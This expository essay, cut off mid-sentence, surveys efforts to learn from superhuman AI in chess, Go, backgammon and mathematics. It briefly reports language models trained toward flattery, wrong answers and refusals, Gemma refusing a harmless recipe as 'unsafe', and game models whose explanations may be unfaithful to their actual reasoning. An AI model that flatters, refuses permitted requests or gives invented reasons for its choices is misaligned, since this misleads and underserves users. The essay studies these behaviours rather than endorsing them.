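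The method has a more basic limit when the learner is already among the best players. Stronger players play the move in position B, so people must be able to learn it, and it cannot be unique to machines. No player is strong enough to provide the same evidence for position C. Maia-3 represents ratings on a scale from 0 to 5000, so it could be used to predict what a person rated 3300 would play, but there are no games by such a person to check the prediction against. A human-like engine can therefore suggest which moves are new to people, but human games cannot show whether people could learn those moves.

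Answering that question requires a student, and Schut and colleagues used an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint as the student in their teachability filter. The results for Leela suggest that such checkpoints are poor models of people, since the weaker ones matched human moves least often. The comparison is indirect, because those human moves came from amateurs and the checkpoints that Schut and colleagues chose may have been much stronger than Leela's early ones. Still, a human-like engine set to grandmaster strength would probably start with knowledge closer to a grandmaster's. Researchers could train it on a concept's prototypes and test whether it then found the right moves in new positions.

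Even this student might learn differently from a person. Maia-3 predicts human moves accurately, but that doesn't show that the same lessons are easy or difficult for it as for people.

Human-like engines could be more immediately useful for designing the tests. Researchers could pair puzzles that such an engine rates as equally hard for strong players, then put one of each pair in the first round and the other in the last, instead of dividing the puzzles at random.

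Maia-3 could also help researchers look for new concepts in superhuman networks. Monroe and colleagues used the same design for a version of Leela, and Leela has beaten Stockfish in tournaments using networks of this design. Their early analysis of Maia-3 found internal features for familiar tactics, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others. Researchers could compare the features of the two networks and study those that appear only in the superhuman Leela network. Schut and colleagues used a similar novelty filter, but here the human side of the comparison would come from a network trained to predict people's moves.

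### Strong engines as partners for weak players

A learner also has to cope with the positions that follow a good move. Hamade and colleagues studied this by having a strong engine and a weak one share control of the same pieces. The weak engine was the Maia network that imitates players rated 1100, roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. The strong engine was usually a small version of Leela that plays at an estimated 3050 Elo.

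The study used two games in which a strong player partners with a weak one. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult each other. In "hand and brain", a variant that people also play, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses a move for a piece of that type.

Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela as the strong partner. One adds a tree search to Maia, so it looks ahead on the assumption that everybody will play like Maia. Another is a version of Leela with further training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia had shared a side. The third, which they call the expector, calculates how well each choice would turn out on average with a weak partner. In the tag-team game, it picks the move *m* with the highest value of

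$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s\,\in\,\{00,\,01,\,10,\,11\}} w(m,s)$$

The two digits of *s* show who makes the next two moves, first for the opponents and then for the expector's own team, with 1 for the strong partner and 0 for the weak one. *w(m, s)* is the chance of winning after those moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that move X gives chances of 70, 30, 76 and 36 percent when *s* is 11, 10, 01 and 00, and move Y gives 65, 55, 70 and 62. An engine that assumed strong play throughout would choose X. The expector chooses Y, which averages 63 percent against 53 for X, because Maia is much less likely to follow Y with a bad move.

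Each alternative, paired with Maia, played at least 1,000 games against Leela paired with Maia. The scores count a draw as half a win:

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Leela with further training | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% or 4.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The expector's last score is for its tag-team version. The version for hand and brain chooses only a type of piece, so it cannot play alone. Leela had separate further training for each game, which gives two scores in the last column.)

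All three were much weaker than Leela in ordinary chess but better partners for Maia. Maia's own scores in the strong partner's role show that weakness alone was no advantage. In the tag-team game, the expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, slightly more than the opposing Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner.

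The expector gained partly by setting traps for the weak player on the other team, so its success does not make it a good teacher. When Hamade and colleagues tested the two effects separately, a version that only set traps scored 62.5 percent, and one that only tried to help its partner scored 57 percent. In hand and brain, Maia's moves were slightly worse under the most successful engine's guidance than they would have been without it, and the team won by giving its opponents difficult positions. The 57 percent result is the most relevant to teaching because it shows that a strong engine can choose moves that leave a weaker player better able to continue.

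The engines also had to predict what kind of mistakes their partners would make. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, the expector designed for Maia scored only 44 percent. It did better with 23 networks that each imitate an individual person. Using the nearest standard Maia as its model of each partner, it had a median score of 53.3 percent and was clearly ahead with 18 of them. A rough model of a human partner can therefore be good enough, but a weakened engine of similar strength is not.

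It may also be safer to overestimate a learner than to underestimate one. Partners designed for the Maia network rated 1900 scored above 50 percent with the network rated 1100 in every combination of method and game. Partners designed for the 1100 network scored below 50 percent with the 1900 network in three of the six combinations. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines designed for weak players took risks to set traps, which failed when stronger players saw through them.

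### From prediction to teaching

All the partners in these experiments were programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human players for later work. People played against Maia-2 and Allie in two other experiments, but neither tested whether they played better afterwards. Tang and colleagues randomly assigned Lichess players to face Maia or Maia-2 and found that they asked for a rematch slightly more often with Maia-2, 41.2 percent of the time compared with 40.3 percent for Maia. Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly Allie matched its opponents and asked the opponents for their opinions. Several liked its human-like mistakes, though others complained that it blundered late in the game or took too long when only one move was reasonable.

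A trial could test whether the human-like engine helps players learn by giving two groups the same amount of study time. One group would study strong moves that the engine rates as just beyond their level, like the one in position B. The other would study moves that a superhuman engine rates as equally strong, chosen without regard to which players could find them. Both groups would then solve new positions without help. If the first group improved more, that would suggest the human-like engine is useful for teaching. But both groups would still have to work out why each move was good, because the engine's percentages don't explain it.

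## Putting machine concepts into words

The four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves without explanation and had to infer the ideas behind them. That can work in chess, where a player can try out a half-formed idea in the next position. In most fields, people also have to state their ideas so that others can question and build on them. A doctor has to justify a diagnosis to colleagues, and a mathematician must write down a proof.

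### The case for new words

People may not have words for what a machine has learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name can lead people to assume that the network's concept matches the human one. A new word would remind them that the two probably differ in ways nobody has worked out.

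A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A complete list of a network's calculations is exact, but nobody can learn anything from it. Hewitt and colleagues consider the statement that AlphaZero readily gives up material for a positional advantage too vague to help people control or trust the system. Schut and colleagues used similar terms to describe the concept that one grandmaster failed to learn, so hearing that description might not have helped the player much. "Fork" is a better model for a new word, because it applies to many positions but is specific enough that a player knows what to look for.

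One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words like "courthouse". New words are therefore convenient, but somebody still has to explain each concept the first time. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it; naming the idea behind move 37, for example, would not help anyone use it.

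### Adding a word to a language model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to create such words and have a language model explain them. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method has five steps:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary, starting with the embedding of an unrelated word such as "accurate".
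2. Collect questions that end with a request for a "[new word] answer". Pair each with an answer that shows some behaviour, such as replying in one sentence, and with an answer typical of the model's normal behaviour.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours answers of the first kind, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
4. Ask the model what the new word means.
5. Put the model's description in place of the new word and measure whether the behaviour returns.

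In its simplest form, the training in step 3 finds the embedding $e$ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, e)$$

where $x_i$ is a question containing the new word and $y_i$ is the desired answer. The researchers got better results with a version that also makes the desired answer more likely relative to the normal one. Since only the new embedding changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

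Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, and trained each word on 2,100 examples. The model never saw definitions of the words. To get a description of each one, they asked the model twelve questions, such as what characterises answers of this kind, and had a larger model condense the replies into one instruction. They also asked for synonyms.

They scored each word or description by how much of the gap it closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98 percent corresponds to answers averaging about two sentences.

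| Behaviour | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

On average, the model's descriptions did nearly as well as the new words, at 83 percent against 92. But the new word for frequent use of "like" produced the full behaviour, while the model's description of it recovered only a third of that behaviour, so a network can evidently respond to a concept that it cannot describe well.

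A description can score highly without being accurate. The description for wrong answers called for random words, strings of characters and misspellings. These instructions made the answers even more wrong than the training examples, but that behaviour is cruder than answering a question incorrectly.

Some descriptions worked on models but would mean nothing to a person. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A description that passes the test in step 5 may therefore still be useless for teaching people.

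The researchers chose the seven behaviours in the table, all of which people already understand. The researchers came closer to a machine's own concept with a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the word, compared with 28 percent when it was given five examples instead. This shows that a word can control a property that people would struggle to define, but not that anyone could learn the property from the word.

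The earlier paper on new words includes a small experiment more relevant to teaching. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between those it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma replied effusively. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. A reader can learn something about Gemma's standards from these replies, since refusals often received its lowest ratings. The effect was modest, with average ratings of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 for the two kinds of request.

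### A tutor that adapts to the learner

A single description cannot suit every learner. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation. It would keep track of what the learner knows and finds confusing, offer help without being asked, and adjust its explanations along the way. The learner would in turn better understand how the model works.

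In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model tutors a human player. The tutor finds that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and uses this to work out what lies within the player's zone of proximal development, meaning what the player can learn with help. It then explains a new concept, "super_chess_37", in small steps through Socratic dialogue and puzzles designed for that player, who can ask questions along the way.

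Kim and colleagues present this as a hypothetical example and report no experiments. They propose testing the player by showing them new positions and asking them to predict what the machine's concept would indicate for each. Where researchers cannot check the concept directly, they could measure whether the player's rating improves.

The tutor would also have to know its concept well enough to explain it. Kim and colleagues concede that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't state the rules. They suggest that the learner's questions could help both sides work out the reasons. They also accept that a cooperative conversation is less suitable when a model may be deceptive.

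Testing such a tutor takes a lot of work because each learner takes the conversation in a different direction. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners during development. The "lack" result is a reason for caution, since a tutor developed this way could end up with explanations that only models can use.

### Explaining an engine's moves in English

Chess engines give moves and numbers, and even the best players can struggle to explain the reasons behind them. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand said in a 2026 interview that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) quote the remark in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, a study of how to turn engine strategies into English.

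Researchers have been building systems that generate chess commentary since at least 2018. Early systems learned from comments that people had posted online, and researchers often scored them by how closely their wording matched human comments. A comment could therefore score well and be wrong about the position. Jaechang Kim and others later extracted concepts such as king safety from a chess engine and gave them to a language model to guide its commentary. Their system explained a move that somebody had already chosen, and they used another language model to evaluate the commentary.

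Cui and colleagues judged a description by how well a player could use it. They had a language model describe the engine's strategy for a puzzle, which consisted of its best moves and its best replies to the opponent's three strongest options at each turn. A player then tried to solve the puzzle using the description. In a stricter version, the researchers tried up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continued with the one the player handled worst.

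Thirty university students tried puzzles from a children's chess manual in this way. The scores below are the estimated chances of winning at the end of the puzzle:

| Help given | Up to three replies tested | Only the engine's top reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Manual's explanation | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Language model's description | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

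With the language model's description, the students closed about 56 percent of the gap to perfect play when the opponent made the expected moves, but only 27 percent when the researchers looked for replies that caused trouble. The students may have been following the main line without fully understanding why it worked. They also had the description while solving the puzzle it described, so the experiment did not test transfer.

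Cui and colleagues also tried giving language models only the names of the concepts in a puzzle. The names were accurate and familiar, but they did not help the stronger model, o3, which scored 0.62 without them and 0.61 with them. With a full description, it scored 0.81. A new word for one of AlphaZero's concepts might not help much either, since a player who knows that a concept applies still has to find the move.

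When o3 solved the students' puzzles under the stricter test, it did better with the language model's description than with the manual's, but the students did slightly better with the manual's. This small difference is another reason not to use models in place of human learners.

### Models that both play and explain

Recent systems both choose a move and explain it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way* that learning from superhuman models is more accessible than ever because models can now explain their reasoning in English. It is too early to say this of the game models below, which play at about the level of human professionals.

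*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LoGos, a language model trained to play Go. It describes the position, compares several moves and then chooses one. In a test on 1,000 positions, the smaller version of LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88 percent of the time, while the best general-purpose model tested did so 34 percent of the time.

The final stage of training rewarded LoGos for choosing a move that KataGo ranked highly, estimating its win rate accurately and using the right format. The reward started at 1 for KataGo's first choice, 0.8 for its second or third and 0.6 for the rest of its top ten, with deductions for inaccurate estimates and weaker moves. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was true, so LoGos could earn full marks even if every reason it gave was false.

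*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a chess model with a more direct connection to an engine. QUEEN joins a network from Leela to a small language model, so that the latter can use Leela's internal activations as it writes. The researchers first trained this connection on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces would attack a square after a given move. To teach the model the format, they then had a larger language model explain 15,000 positions and trained QUEEN on the explanations that contained no illegal moves or mistakes.

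After that, QUEEN learned from its own look-ahead. It proposed three promising moves in a position and explained the position that each would lead to. Another language model merged the three explanations into one for the original position. Bhaskar and colleagues discarded the merged explanation if Stockfish found its line worse than the line QUEEN had given before, and trained QUEEN on the rest. Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess but below the rating of the Leela network it draws on.

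QUEEN's explanations are less reliable than its moves. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6 percent of the time, but its whole line avoided one only 68.8 percent of the time. So in more than a fifth of the puzzles, it recommended a sound move but supported it with a flawed line.

Stockfish could check the lines of play but not the prose, so Bhaskar and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6-Sol rate the explanations from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly. GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations scored highest for concepts, at 3.61, which may partly reflect a preference for its own style. Bhaskar and colleagues think false claims about concepts can remain after the explanations are merged and then be used in the next round of training.

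### Does the explanation give the real reason?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the system computed. A model that writes well can produce a convincing reason for almost any move, so good writing is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

To test whether QUEEN merely copied Leela's move and added an explanation afterwards, Bhaskar and colleagues took 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly equally good. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. This rules out simple copying, but QUEEN could still choose its own move first and then make up the reasons. In an example the researchers published, the text names the move before explaining why it is good. The disagreement also limits what people can learn about Leela, because QUEEN's explanation of a different move cannot be the reason for Leela's.

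A transfer test can show whether an explanation helps people, but an unfaithful explanation might pass. For example, a commentator who invents a sound reason for an engine's move is still teaching good chess. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, accept a similar standard. They say new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness, and they count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful. This standard is enough for a player who wants to improve, but someone who needs to know when the system will fail needs a faithful explanation.

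Researchers could test whether learners benefit from explanations based on the engine's network by giving two groups the same solutions with different explanations. One group's explanations would come from a model connected to the network, and the other's from an equally fluent model given only the moves. A third group would study the solutions alone. If both sets of explanations helped equally, the connection to the network would have made no difference to learning.

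Kim and colleagues' prediction test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. A player could read an explanation of one of AlphaZero's concepts, look at 20 pairs of new positions and choose the position in each pair that scores higher on the concept vector. A player who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. The player would not have to find a move, so a calculation error could not hide their understanding of the concept.

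As with the medical images, correct predictions could still be based on the wrong feature. For example, an explanation might describe a concept as attacking the king when the vector tracks open lines for the rooks. The test would therefore also need positions with open lines far from either king, and attacks that don't involve the rooks.

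## Early cases from endgame databases and backgammon

Chess experts began studying perfect machine play in the late 1970s, using endgame databases. An endgame database gives the best move in every position with a particular small set of pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. These moves are certain to be best because the database covers every position, but it doesn't explain them, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to work out the ideas alone.

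A program builds the table by working backwards. It starts with every position in which the player to move is in checkmate and marks it as lost. If a player can move to a lost position for the opponent, the program marks the position as won. If every move gives the opponent a won position, it marks the position as lost. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the positions left over are draws. If *d(p)* is the number of moves from position *p* to checkmate, counting each player's moves separately, then

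$$d(p)=\begin{cases}1+\min_q d(q) & \text{if } p \text{ is won, over moves to lost positions } q\\ 1+\max_q d(q) & \text{if } p \text{ is lost, over all moves}\end{cases}$$

with *d* = 0 at checkmate. The winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible.

### Walter Browne and the queen against the rook

In 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, brought a table for the queen against rook endgame to a conference in Toronto. It covered four million positions, according to Michie's *Human Window on the World* (1985). The side with the queen wins nearly all of them, and masters could ordinarily do so against any human defender. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, repeatedly failed to beat the table's defence. According to Michie's account, which appears in van Emden and Vellino's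 *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, the two players then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor Thompson could provide them.

Other top players also expected an easy win. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, they would say "But that is quite easy" and then fail. One of them was Walter Browne, a grandmaster who won the United States championship several times.

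In 1978 Browne played the side with the queen in a position where perfect play would win the rook or give checkmate within 31 moves. He had 50 moves, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves he saw that he would not finish in time and conceded the draw. He studied the ending and tried again later that month from a different position. This time he won the rook on move 50, as Rubery recounts in *Mark Rubery Chess*.

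DavidMMIX, a blogger who annotated the games in *Browne v Belle*, points out that Browne repeatedly used zugzwang in the last 16 moves of the win. In zugzwang, a player would be safe if they could pass but has to make a damaging move. The French master Philidor had published the basic zugzwang of this ending in 1777. The rook stands beside its king, and wherever the rook moves, the queen can win it, usually after a series of checks that ends in an attack on both king and rook. Players therefore already knew the position to aim for, but not how to reach it against a defender who sometimes moves the rook far from its king, where it looks exposed but the queen cannot trap it.

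Browne's second game was a small transfer test, since he faced a new position without the table's help. He probably learned something, but two games are too few to show how much. The second position may have been easier, and he would not have won if he had wasted one more move.

### John Roycroft and the two bishops

In the early 1980s, Thompson's database for two bishops against a knight showed that the bishops always win, except in some positions where the defender draws quickly, though the win can take 66 moves. This overturned the view, held by authorities since 1851, that the knight's side could draw if it reached a particular defensive position near a corner. In 1972 John Roycroft, an English endgame scholar, had shown that the bishops could drive the defender out of that position, but he left open whether the defender could set it up again in another corner.

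A student can learn from one sentence that the bishops win, but learning how to win with them is much harder. In 1984 Donald Michie, who proposed the three criteria for machine learning, began a research programme in which Roycroft studied the database. Michie and his colleagues then tested how well Roycroft could play the ending. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that he could not master all of it but achieved "at least partial mastery". They describe him as the world's foremost endgame scholar, so a lack of background knowledge is unlikely to explain why he did not master the rest. With only one student, they could not tell whether the ending was too complex or whether he needed a better way to study it.

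They next chose two bishops against a queen, an ending with about a hundred million positions, which they expected to be even harder. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the database and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the grandmasters. That may be true, but busy people also have other reasons to ignore requests for unpaid analysis, and the researchers had no easier ending for comparison.

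Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted software that would find concepts in such databases and then teach them to experts, much as Schut and colleagues later tried with AlphaZero. They reported good progress on finding concepts, using programs by Stephen Muggleton that invent intermediate concepts from raw data. They also found that a supposedly perfect database needs checking. The only method they knew was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two. After they moved their systems to a new computer, they spent five months tracking down discrepancies.

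### The human window

Michie explained these difficulties by arguing that people can use a strategy only if it requires neither too much memory nor too much calculation. He called the range of strategies that meet both conditions the human window. Ai and colleagues later described a related cognitive window, which sets similar limits on a machine's explanations.

Van Emden and Vellino describe four ways to program queen against rook and ask of each whether a person could understand it and whether a person could carry it out:

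| Way to choose a move | Understandable? | Usable by a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the position in the full table | No | Yes |
| Search every line to the end | Yes | No |
| Match the type of position to a move | Yes | Yes |
| Match the type of position to a short-term goal, then search for a way to reach it | Yes | Yes |

The full table counts as usable because a person could look up moves in a printed copy, but during a game the player would have to memorise it. At ten seconds per position, reading its four million entries once would take about 15 months without a break. Searching to the end requires almost no memory beyond the rules of chess, but the win can be 31 moves away. Only the last two methods fall inside the window.

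A compact program can still be hard for people to memorise or understand. Michie (1982) compared three ways for a computer to make a difficult classification in chess. Search took 7.67 milliseconds and 2,100 words of computer memory, while a look-up table took 1.12 milliseconds and 67,700 words. A machine-generated decision tree, which classifies a position through a sequence of questions, was the fastest at 0.96 milliseconds and needed only 2,500 words. But 2,500 words of computer memory can hold far more questions than a player would want to memorise, and questions that suit a computer may not correspond to anything a player would recognise on the board.

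This also limits an argument that van Emden and Vellino make about cost. Memory and processing power both cost money, and a program that saves as much as possible on one needs an enormous amount of the other. The cheapest program should therefore use a moderate amount of each, with rules and goals replacing both the table and the full search. They concede that for queen against rook this matters only in an idealised market, since the cheapest real computers can easily hold the whole table. The full game has around 10^50 positions, so a compromise is unavoidable. AlphaZero compromises by combining a network with search, yet researchers have extracted only a few of its ideas, so a balance that suits a computer may not suit a person.

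Michie cared about the window because he expected people to supervise machines. One of his examples was a rolling mill at the Dutch steel company Hoogovens in the 1970s, where operators could override a computer if they suspected a malfunction. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. After they learned not to, they failed to intervene when they should have.

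Some endings may have no strategy that people can learn. Thompson later computed endings with six pieces and found that best play with rook and knight against two knights can last 262 moves. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer and former championship player, thought a grandmaster understood those moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. His reaction doesn't prove that the ending has no learnable strategy, since a slower win might follow a simpler plan.

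### John Nunn's principles

John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, used Thompson's databases to correct older analysis and work out plans that people could follow. He published three books on endings from this work between 1992 and 1995. In *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, he divides queen against rook into four phases. The attacker first brings up the king and drives the enemy king towards the edge. The defender can then use the rook to hold the fourth row from the edge, later the third and finally the second, and the attacker has to break each defence in turn. The last phase leads to Philidor's position.

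These phases give the attacker a series of nearer goals, like the last method in van Emden and Vellino's comparison, but players still need to memorise. Nunn thinks a strong player can probably work out how to break the second-row defence during a game, but has to know beforehand how to break the third-row defence. In the third-row defence, the attacker's queen stands on what looks like a dominating square, and the winning plan begins by moving it away. The rook then has no safe square on its row, so the defending king has to retreat. According to Nunn, knowing how to win from two positions is enough for this phase.

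Teachers sometimes prefer a winning method that takes a few moves longer than the database's because it is more systematic and so easier to remember. A player who follows the slower method still wins, but would lose marks under an answer key like the one in the grandmaster study, which accepted only the machine's choice.

Nunn's books show that an expert can turn parts of a database into correct statements, but not how many readers can then play the endings. In 2006, more than a decade after the book on pawnless endings, Alexander Morozevich, one of the world's leading grandmasters, failed to win with a queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook. He missed a quiet queen move that would have won the rook, and Jakovenko then forced a stalemate. A principle can be in print for decades without most experts being able to use it, particularly if they seldom practise it.

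### TD-Gammon and the opening roll

Backgammon players learned from a machine more easily. Each player rolls dice to move 15 checkers around a board of 24 points and then off it. If a checker is alone on a point, an opponent who lands there sends it back to the start.

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, developed TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to estimate each player's chances by playing against itself. It considered the possible moves for each roll and chose the one that led to the position it rated best. After each turn, it adjusted its earlier estimates towards the new one, and at the end towards the actual result. The rule for changing its weights *w* was

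$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at turn $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how each weight affected the estimate at turn $k$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes the adjustment smaller for turns further in the past. If a player's estimated chance of winning rose from 50 to 60 percent, the network would raise its estimates for the positions that led there. Tesauro started with random weights, though the stronger versions also received some hand-designed features of the board.

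In 1995 Tesauro reported that a version of TD-Gammon trained on 1.5 million games had finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, after 40 games. By that measure the program was about as good as the best human players, but not yet superhuman. It could still teach them something, because equally strong players can have different weaknesses.

One difference between TD-Gammon and most experts was how they played an opening roll of 4 and 1. Most experts used the 4 to move a checker from the 13-point to the 9-point and the 1 to put a lone checker on their own 5-point, hoping to add a second checker on the next turn and secure a valuable point. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit the checker on the 5-point, which then has to travel 20 points further. TD-Gammon played the 4 the same way but used the 1 to separate the two checkers at the back, where a checker that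 is hit loses very little ground.

Experts could not settle such a close question from their own games, because luck with the dice hides a small advantage. They needed a rollout, in which someone plays the same position to the end many times with new dice and averages the results. People had long done this by hand, but a computer could do it thousands of times. If the result of a game varies with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, 10,000 games with each move would measure the difference between them with a standard error of

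$$1.3\sqrt{\frac{2}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.018$$

points per game. An advantage of 0.04 would then stand out from chance. A roll of 4 and 1 starts only one game in 15, so players would need about 300,000 ordinary games to collect the same evidence.

The rollouts favoured TD-Gammon's move, and Tesauro reported that most experts had switched to it. Because TD-Gammon played both sides in its rollouts, its own mistakes might favour one opening over the other, and playing more games would not remove that bias. Still, a rollout tests an opening by playing the game on from it instead of relying on the network's first estimate, and experts could also try the move in tournaments.

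Backgammon players found this lesson easy because they had only two serious moves to compare, a statistical test could show which was better, and they could state the result as a short rule. The lesson met the three conditions that Brinkmann and colleagues propose for a lasting change, and the rollout made the advantage visible. Roycroft, by contrast, had to find his own rules for an ending that could last 66 moves, in which one mistake could undo many moves of progress.

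Players' switch to TD-Gammon's move suggests that they agreed with the program, but a player could make the switch without understanding why the new move is better. Unlike AlphaGo's move 37, though, this move answers a position that keeps recurring, so a player who memorises it can keep using it.

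## Patterns that networks pointed out to mathematicians

Unexplained answers are less useful to mathematicians than to backgammon players, because a pattern that holds in a million examples may fail in the next one, and only a proof rules that out. A pattern can still help mathematicians by suggesting what to prove.

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure for using a neural network to suggest possible patterns to mathematicians. Most of the team worked at DeepMind. Three were university mathematicians: András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, who study knots, and Geordie Williamson, who works in representation theory (the study of abstract algebra through matrices). The procedure led to a new theorem about knots, and to a new formula and a conjecture in representation theory.

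### Testing a hunch with a network

The mathematician starts with a guess that two properties of the same objects are related. The researchers compute both properties for many objects and train a network to predict the second from the first. If it predicts no better than chance on new objects, the guess is probably not worth pursuing, though a different kind of network might still succeed. If it does better, the properties are related, at least in the sample. The researchers then find which inputs the predictions depend on most. The mathematician uses that information to propose a formula, checks it against more examples, and either tries to prove it or repeats the process with different inputs.

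Davies and colleagues illustrate this with a relation that Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century. Suppose that nobody knew it, and that a network had to predict how many faces a solid such as a cube has from its number of corners *V*, its number of edges *E*, its volume and its surface area. The answer is *E* − *V* + 2, which for a cube is 12 − 8 + 2 = 6. To find the important inputs, the researchers use gradient attribution, which measures how much the network's output *f* would change if one input changed slightly. A simple version gives input *i* the score

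$$r_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\right|$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the list of inputs for the $k$th of $n$ examples. If the network had learned Euler's formula exactly, corners and edges would each score 1, and volume and surface area would score 0. The mathematician would then know which two inputs to think about, but not how to combine them. The scores wouldn't even show that corners count negatively, because the formula takes absolute values.

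The scores can also mislead. They depend on the units of each input, so the inputs need a common scale. If two inputs carry the same information, the network may rely on either or both, so the scores may differ between training runs. One check is to train a new network on the high-scoring inputs alone and see whether it does as well as the original.

### Knots and the natural slope

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string in three-dimensional space. Two loops are the same knot if one can be deformed into the other without cutting the string. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same under such deformations.

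The signature is an invariant from algebra. Every knot forms the edge of some two-sided surface, and a symmetric matrix can record how loops drawn on that surface link with one another. The signature is the matrix's number of positive eigenvalues minus its number of negative ones. For one version of the trefoil, the simplest knot, the matrix can be

$$\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. The trefoil's mirror image has signature 2.

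Other invariants come from geometry. For nearly all the knots in standard tables, though not the trefoil, the space around the knot has a natural geometry with constant negative curvature. Mathematicians call these knots hyperbolic. Each has only one such geometry, so measurements made in it, such as the volume of the space, are invariants.

Close to the knot, this space narrows into an endless tube called the cusp. A cross-section of the tube is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and cutting the torus open gives a flat parallelogram. One side is the meridian, a loop around the string, and the other is the longitude, which runs along the string. Two complex numbers, μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude, give the length and direction of each side. If the parallelogram is turned so that λ is a real number, three numbers describe it: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

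Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from a longer list of hyperbolic invariants, and it did much better than chance. The inputs with the highest attribution scores were the three numbers that describe the cusp. The researchers then trained a second network on those three numbers alone. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the result decisive evidence that the three numbers contain almost all the information about the signature.

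The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new invariant, the natural slope:

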